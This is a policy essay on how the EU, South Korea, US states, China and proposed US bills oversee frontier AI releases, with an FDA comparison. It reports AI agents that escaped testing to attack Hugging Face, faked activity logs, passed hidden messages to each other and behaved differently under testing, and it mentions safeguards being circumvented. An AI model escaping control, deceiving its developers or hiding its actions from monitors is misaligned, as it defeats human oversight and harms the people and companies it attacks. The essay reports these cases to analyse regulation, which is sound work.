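The usual objection to penalty rules is that a fine comes too late to recall published weights. For open-weight models, this objection would be close to decisive if the Commission could only impose fines.

The July implementing regulation provides a faster remedy. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the act protects, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. These measures expressly include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests the company has broken the act. This power is the nearest thing to a veto in the European system, and it took effect on 10 August 2026.

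For example, a developer planning to publish a model's weights in June might notify the Commission in January that the model, still in training, will pass the threshold. In April an employee reports through the whistleblower channel that the company has dropped its tests for biological weapons. The AI Office asks for the test results, and the company has none. The Commission can then forbid the release without waiting to impose a fine, and the weights stay on the company's servers until the company has done its assessment.

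For this to happen, the Office would need, among other things, to learn of the problem in time, and the most informative document, the model report, may not arrive until launch day. Staff cannot digest a report of several hundred pages the same day, and the law doesn't make the company wait while they read. So the Office has to use the months between the notification and the launch, when it has the least material.

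The Commission also needs an infringement of the act before it can use this power. If a developer has run every test, written every report and honestly concluded that the risk is acceptable, the Commission may struggle to identify a rule the company has broken, even if it thinks the conclusion reckless. It could argue that the company failed in its duty to reduce systemic risks, but the two sides would then be arguing about scientific judgement in a hurry. If the lawyers are right that the act does not cover testing before release, a company that has not yet released a model may not have infringed the act at all.

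The interim power's legal basis is also open to challenge. The power appears in an implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted to set out the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines. The act itself lets the Commission "request" that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company if it refuses. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a stronger power than lawmakers granted. No court has ruled on this, and the Commission has not announced any use of the power.

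The objection to fines is weaker for hosted models, because the Commission can still request changes after the AI Office has read the report. A large company that wants to keep selling in the EU has strong reasons to comply with a withdrawal request, even though the only penalty for refusing is a fine. The European system is therefore weakest against a developer that plans to publish weights and has little European business to lose.

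### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has adopted a similar approach with much smaller penalties. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. As in the EU, they need no approval before release. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for defying such an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The ministry has also promised not to impose fines until at least January 2027. Even after that, the maximum fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, so the Korean law relies far more than the EU's on companies wanting to stay on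 good terms with the government.

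## Enforcement by US states: California, New York and Illinois

Congress has never passed a law on frontier models, so the closest American counterparts to the European and Korean statutes are state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

The simplest argument for state action is that Congress has not acted. According to the Daily Herald, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said before signing SB 315 that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests". State attorneys general also had the authority to sue businesses for deceiving or endangering the public long before AI, and they already have the lawyers and subpoena powers to do it.

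Supporters can also argue that several enforcers are harder to capture than one. A developer that wins over a federal agency, or the president who controls it, still faces attorneys general from both parties, most of whom answer to their own voters. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, is a Republican. The argument is stronger for enforcing laws than for writing them, because California and New York both weakened their laws before those laws took effect.

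### Safety frameworks that bind their authors

The three laws share the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and post a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state and protect employees who raise concerns.

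In the framework, the company must explain how it will prevent catastrophic risks, which Fortune (2026) describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The laws require the company to keep its own promises, but they don't set the tests a model must pass or a limit on acceptable risk.

Under SB 53, California can sue a developer for a penalty if it breaks a promise in its own framework. Before 2026, critics could do little but complain. For example, a developer might promise that outside experts will attack a model's safeguards for four weeks before any release, then cut this to one week after a rival announces a launch. The state could now sue over that cut, but not if the developer had promised only one week of testing, or testing "where appropriate". A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

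Singer, Bateman and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" in a 2026 report of the same name from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies know most about their models, so the law leaves them to design the precautions and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues also value the evidence that the law generates, because legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait.

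Verification is the weaker part of California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state relying on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 gives no California official the EU AI Office's power to demand access to a model and test it.

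### The offices in each state

In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Members of the public can also report incidents. The California Legislature's text of SB 53 requires large developers to send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which gives the state some information about unreleased models.

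Only California's Attorney General can sue for violations of SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million each. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 percent of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum is at least 3 percent. The Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether to update the law's definitions, but it cannot change them.

New York has created an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and already enforces cybersecurity rules against them. Large developers must register with the office, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. These powers may let New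 York clarify or tighten its requirements without a new statute. California's emergency office has no comparable powers. According to Mondaq, the New York office will also assess how well developers comply and publish annual reports.

New York's Attorney General can sue to enforce the law's main duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office can enforce certain provisions against large developers itself, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

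Illinois has the same maximum penalties, and only its Attorney General can enforce the law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. This partly addresses the complaint that nobody checks whether developers comply. If a company skipped three of the four weeks of testing it had promised, an auditor who asked for the records would probably notice. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and if its framework is weak, the auditor can only certify that the company followed it.

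### The deployment ban that New York dropped

None of the three laws lets an official stop a release. SB 53 requires a developer to post its report before launch, but doesn't require anyone in government to read or approve it. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises this choice, arguing that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and bases rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

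New York came closer to a release standard. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No official would have approved models in advance, but New York's Attorney General could have enforced a rule on the release itself, regardless of what the company had promised in its framework. California's vetoed SB 1047 contained much the same prohibition.

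Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's approach and dropped the ban. They also dropped a duty to commission annual independent audits, which the firm described in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois adopted that duty in July.

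Hochul's objection has some force, because a developer cannot easily tell in advance what a judge will consider an unreasonable risk, and even specialists disagree about how dangerous particular models are. But a company that must follow its own framework decides how specific that duty is. By removing the uncertain legal standard for developers, the amendments left the state without any standard of its own for judging whether a release is unsafe.

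### SB 53 in its first year

The first public allegation of a breach came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute shows that rules companies write for themselves can be hard to enforce, because a company can defend itself with a plausible reading of its own vague wording. There is no public record of a penalty.

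The break-in at Hugging Face was a much bigger test. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part in the attack. Yet a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Californians learned about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

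*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how this could happen. All three state laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass death or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

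The fourth category was the only one that might have applied. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would escape and attack a real company, so the incident arguably fell outside a test designed to elicit that behavior. In July it was less clear that the models had deceived OpenAI. The evidence for deception grew in late August, after the hearing, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left one another secret messages. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk was harder to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

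According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators narrowed the definition by amending the bill to limit certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The narrower definition spared companies from reporting every alarming test result, but it also meant that the state could miss near misses. The state might learn most from reports of these, since a disaster that killed 50 people would reach the news anyway.

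Even if an incident had to be reported, officials would learn little from the report. Arnold and Llerena note that the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Officials need to know how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to notice the escape, and whether it had missed earlier warnings. METR and Redwood could answer some of these questions because OpenAI gave them access, but it limited them to 18 days of activity and excluded its own handling of the incident.

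The number of incident reports California has received isn't publicly known. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the governor, legislators, federal agencies and other appropriate state bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymised summaries in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

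The Next Web reports that OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53 (*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. His claim is plausible but hard to prove, and critics of SB 1047 could reply that a duty to report an escape does not prevent one.

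### California's suit against OpenAI

The state has so far taken its strongest action under other laws. Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme. His office had already sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images made by its chatbot, according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He later opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September.

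On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against activities that endanger the community, and lawyers have used it against polluters and opioid makers.

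According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control, while it removed their safeguards and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the figures are right, the subpoena and investigation uncovered incidents that SB 53's reporting system had not made public.

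OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Its rivals have disclosed similar incidents, but this answers the charge of unfairness better than it answers the charge of misleading the public.

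The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum for a single breach of SB 53. The other remedies matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how it operates. Such an order could require secure test environments or constant monitoring, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed.

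An order of this kind is probably the closest any of these states comes to controlling releases. If an attorney general could show that a company was about to launch a model under false safety claims, or in a way that endangered the public, the attorney general might ask a judge to forbid the launch until the company fixed the problem. Nobody has tried this with a frontier model. The judge would want strong evidence, which the state would have to gather before the launch without a right to test the model. Bonta's suit took four months to file and concerns an attack that had already happened.

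General laws also let more plaintiffs sue. Private groups cannot sue under SB 53, but four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, have used the Unfair Competition Law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) concerns the same kind of escape and asks for a court order. According to Boone, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Supporters of state action now have the many enforcers they hoped for, but those enforcers are relying on judges to work out the standards case by case.

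### The federal challenge

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money under the order, and officials were asked to draft legislation for Congress.

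An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law when Congress legislates or when an agency acts under a power Congress gave it. Otherwise the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution. One argument named in the order is that state AI laws improperly regulate interstate commerce. A developer offers the same model in all fifty states, so a California rule affects what people can use in Texas.

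The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument difficult to sustain. The Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs affected. A state law that treats local and outside companies alike is not invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. SB 53 applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and several of the main ones are based in the state. SB 53 has remained in force throughout 2026, and there is no public record of a court blocking it or either of the other two laws.

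The administration has also looked for an agency that could preempt state laws without a new statute. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, opened an inquiry into whether it could do so. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes the inquiry as part of a longer campaign against the states' right to protect their residents.

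Congress could override state AI laws but has repeatedly declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That autumn, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They argued that AI posed serious risks, especially to children, and that states must be free to use existing laws and write new ones. Congress left the provision out, and the executive order followed.

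The latest attempt is a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which would displace state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The draft targets laws that specifically regulate model development. A suit like Bonta's, brought under laws that apply to every business, might therefore survive it, although OpenAI would surely dispute that.

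### The patchwork argument

Opponents of state laws warn of a patchwork that would require developers to meet different definitions and deadlines in dozens of states. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as adding to an "emerging patchwork". Compliance costs are hardest on smaller companies, though the $500 million threshold exempts them from the most demanding requirements.

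Even Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting laws, accept that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still prefers federal regulation and would create an AI safety institute to provide it.

However, the complaint about conflicting rules is weak for the three frontier laws. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and the two now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company can publish one framework for both. The remaining differences are manageable. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline, and one that commissions an audit for Illinois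 breaks no rule elsewhere. California and Illinois have also barred their cities and counties from adding their own rules.

The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". Illinois legislators intended this. They estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), and few developers would give up that much business to avoid publishing a safety framework.

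State rules are more likely to diverge from 2027. New York's office can write its own rules, and on 7 December 2026 Californian legislators introduced several bills that go well beyond SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who supports two of them, explains in *RTFB* that AB 1 would build on the present law. The far more ambitious SB 27 would limit how much computing power companies devote to using AI for AI research, delay the use of new models in that research, and potentially let the state cap how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively, but now considers the situation urgent and no longer thinks it credible to wait for a federal law.

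If SB 27 passed, the main objection to state action would shift from paperwork to the concern that one state could slow the development of models used worldwide, with voters elsewhere having no say. The bill's supporters could answer that Congress has had years to act and can still replace California's rules with national ones.

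## The case for approval before release: China's filing system and proposals for a licensing agency

California, New York and Illinois can punish a developer that breaks its promises, but they cannot make it delay a model's release. Supporters of approval before release want a public body with that power because they worry about irreversible harms, such as an epidemic started with the help of a downloaded model.

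The dispute is largely about who should bear the burden of uncertainty, since people often don't know how dangerous a new model is before its launch. A penalty rule lets the release go ahead anyway, so the public carries the risk of a mistake, while an approval rule makes the company bear the losses from delay. If a regulator wrongly holds back a safe model for three months, people lose three months' use of it, but the loss from releasing a dangerous model may be permanent. That is a reason to guard harder against releasing a dangerous model, even if that mistake is much rarer.

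Requiring approval also gives companies a reason to look for problems in their models. A developer that faces only fines may prefer not to run a test whose result could be used in court, but one that needs evidence to launch has to produce it. Because its rivals need approval too, a company that spends a month fixing a fault has less reason to fear that a competitor will skip the repair.

### China's filing system

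China has required something close to approval since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. A company must file before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice covers most public chatbots. A bank that builds an assistant only for its own staff does not have to file.

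In Chinese law, a filing is formally weaker than a licence, because the applicant is notifying the authorities of something it is entitled to do. But this filing works more like a licence, because the CAC can withhold the filing number, and a service cannot lawfully open to the public without one.

The company first assesses its own service, or hires someone to do it. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office checks the documents and tries out the service, then passes the filing to the CAC in Beijing for further review. A company that only builds an application on somebody else's filed model has the lighter duty of registering with the local office.

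The Measures set no deadline for the review. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public about two weeks after the Measures took effect, but applicants since then have often had to allow several months. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Many of these are small services for a single industry, so the total is weak evidence of how closely officials examine the most capable models.

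Under the Measures, regulators can warn or publicly criticize a provider that breaks the rules, order it to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspend its service. The power to fine comes from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The CAC can also have a foreign service blocked.

### What the Chinese review tests

China's cybersecurity standards committee published the detailed requirements in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect on 1 November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical advice.

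The pass marks are unusually precise. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a third set that it ought to answer. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that declines to discuss anything political. The company must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable.

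Hardly any of this concerns catastrophic risk. The 2024 document urges companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test for these dangers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of weapons knowledge at more length, but it is non-binding guidance. A model could therefore pass the content tests even if it would be very useful for hacking a power grid.

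Downloadable weights are also largely outside the system, which controls what Chinese users read on hosted services. The Measures regulate services offered to the public in China, so a developer needs a filing to run a chatbot there but does not need approval to upload its weights for anyone to download, even though that release cannot be reversed. Another company that uses those weights in a public Chinese service has its own duties.

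China's experience weakens the claim that approval must cripple an industry. Its developers have worked under this system for more than three years, and UK AISI found that their leading open models were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. But the review is fairly easy and standardised because officials already know which answers they dislike. Testing whether a model could help design a virus is much harder, so the Chinese record provides little evidence of how long that would take or how often it would succeed.

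### Hawley and Blumenthal: compulsory testing without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework proposed a licensing body, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect.

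Under the bill, a developer's duties would begin when it took steps to start a training run. It would have to join the programme and, on request, hand over the model's code, weights and training data. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties, and the fine for a breach would be at least $1 million a day. The bill expressly counts open-source release as deployment, so it covers the models that the White House framework exempts.

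The department would test for "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, use of the model as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and behaviour meant to deceive the model's operators. The list also includes significant erosion of civil liberties and healthy labour markets, which would be hard to measure by testing a single model in a laboratory. Some definitions are very loose. Loss of control, for example, includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that exceeds a requested word limit.

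The department would then give the developer a formal report, but the bill sets no score that a model must reach. A company that had cooperated fully could release its model even if the report found that the model had tried to disable its own shutdown mechanism. The bill also leaves unclear whether a developer must wait for the tests to finish before releasing a model. A Secretary who wanted to delay a launch might keep asking for material and argue that the company had not yet complied. The bill creates no special appeal against this, but the company could presumably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress has mostly barred such suits over export controls.

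The bill makes more sense as a way to gather evidence for a later licensing law. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would also draw up options, up to and including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities). It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action by June 2026 beyond referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the bill was introduced.

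Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a similar duty, with the NSA as the recipient instead. Under his bill, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would hand over a model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day that an unsubmitted model stayed available. That is a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's fine, and a frontier developer might pay it for a few weeks to beat a rival.

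### Sanders and Casar: a pause, then a charter

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with an advisory board of experts. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans to the department before building a model and get the department's final approval before releasing it to the public. Casar argues that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

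Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that development of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would first stop immediately and not resume until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The threshold for stopping work is the same one the EU uses to decide who must assess risks and report on them. The pause could last for years because governments seldom set up and staff a whole department quickly. CAISI, which has a far smaller job, still had no permanent director in November.

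The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it partly as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Most people would expect the word to mean something more capable, and a prosecutor could argue that existing models meet this definition. A second definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

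The bill would also bar anyone from developing, owning, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists the first as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research and to hack into computers, which is another of the traits. If that description is accurate, the bill would outlaw models already on sale, even if they passed safety tests. The department could then approve only systems without the abilities that make frontier models worth selling.

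Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. With definitions this broad, an engineer could have trouble knowing whether a project was legal. The sponsors' summary describes these penalties but no way for a company to contest a refusal of approval, which is an odd gap when one department could close a business.

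Some people inside the industry support the bill anyway. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts most of the diagnosis. He wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even for several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Someone can support approval before release and oppose this bill, because the ban and the approval process don't depend on each other.

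The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has already turned to a narrower proposal, saying in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year because AI models were already hacking other companies, his office reports in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

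The bill would make large developers keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a hosted system whose training compute would cost more than $100 million.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence and finding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The bill would not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

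Its appeal procedure is the clearest in any of these bills. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the Secretary didn't respond for five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It would have to obey the order in the meantime, because a petition to the Secretary doesn't suspend it, and disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

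*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face attack and the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. In the Anthropic case, the bill would probably have given the Secretary no power to act, because although Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the model had not resisted shutdown, hidden anything or caused a disaster. A shutdown order also cannot recall published weights. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9917 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the bill as referred to the House Homeland Security Committee. Like the other bills, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

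### Third Way's plan and Amodei's proposal

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes the simplest form of approval. Before each launch, an independent evaluator would have to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?", and the company could not release the model if the answer was no. The evaluator could be CAISI or a private assessor licensed by the government.

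Sexton argues mainly that the government already blocks models, but without rules for doing so. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Fable 5 and asks whether officials would have responded the same way to a report of a jailbreak in GPT-5.5. A statutory test would at least apply to the makers of both models. Under Sexton's proposal, decisions to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Sexton also wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year.

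The memo calls for transparency but doesn't define "safe" or describe an appeals process. It also acknowledges that a future White House could abuse a power held by CAISI. Private assessors might reduce that danger, but under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary could still suspend a model in an emergency. Third Way's plan is only a memo, and Sexton notes that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the draft Great American AI Act would require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model.

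Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. Under a regime that Anthropic proposed on 10 June 2026, which has not been enacted, the government could block a model that failed its tests. Two days later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, although no such statute existed. Large developers stand to gain from an approval requirement because they can afford the paperwork more easily than newcomers can, but the proposal would also restrict Anthropic's own launches.

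### How the FDA decides

Sexton compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy. Cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly checks them afterwards. Medicines are the better precedent, and their history is directly relevant to the design of an AI law.

Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. OpenAI's blueprint would similarly let a developer proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more data, and the drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring FDA approval before a drug could be sold, along with proof that it worked.

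That proof depends on endpoints, the outcomes a trial measures, such as survival or blood pressure. A company can agree on them with the FDA before the trial begins, so both sides know what would count as success. The FDA then weighs the benefits against the risks for a stated group of patients. It approves some quite dangerous cancer drugs because the cancer is more dangerous than the drug.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to fund faster reviews. In return, the FDA aims to decide most applications for new drugs within ten months, or six for priority cases, after an initial 60-day filing period. If it misses the target, the drug is not automatically approved. The fee for a full application now exceeds $4 million, so four such fees would exceed CAISI's annual budget, even at Sexton's figure of $15 million.

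Faster FDA review seems to have helped patients overall. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that it saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that were later withdrawn. This supports the complaint that delays also harm people. Sexton admits that the FDA can take years, and cites a sunscreen ingredient it approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

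Approval before release also misses some safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety announcement. Such problems were more common among products approved close to the review deadline. An AI law that gives a small staff 30 days to review a model may carry a similar risk.

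### Where the comparison with medicines fails

An AI regulator would lack the agreed endpoints that drug regulators use to judge trials. Testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but there is no accepted test for loss of human control, and no statute sets a limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen. Drug trials estimate what usually happens to patients, whereas a safety test for a frontier model has to find the worst thing a determined attacker could make it do, and attackers keep looking after the test ends. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which drugs don't do.

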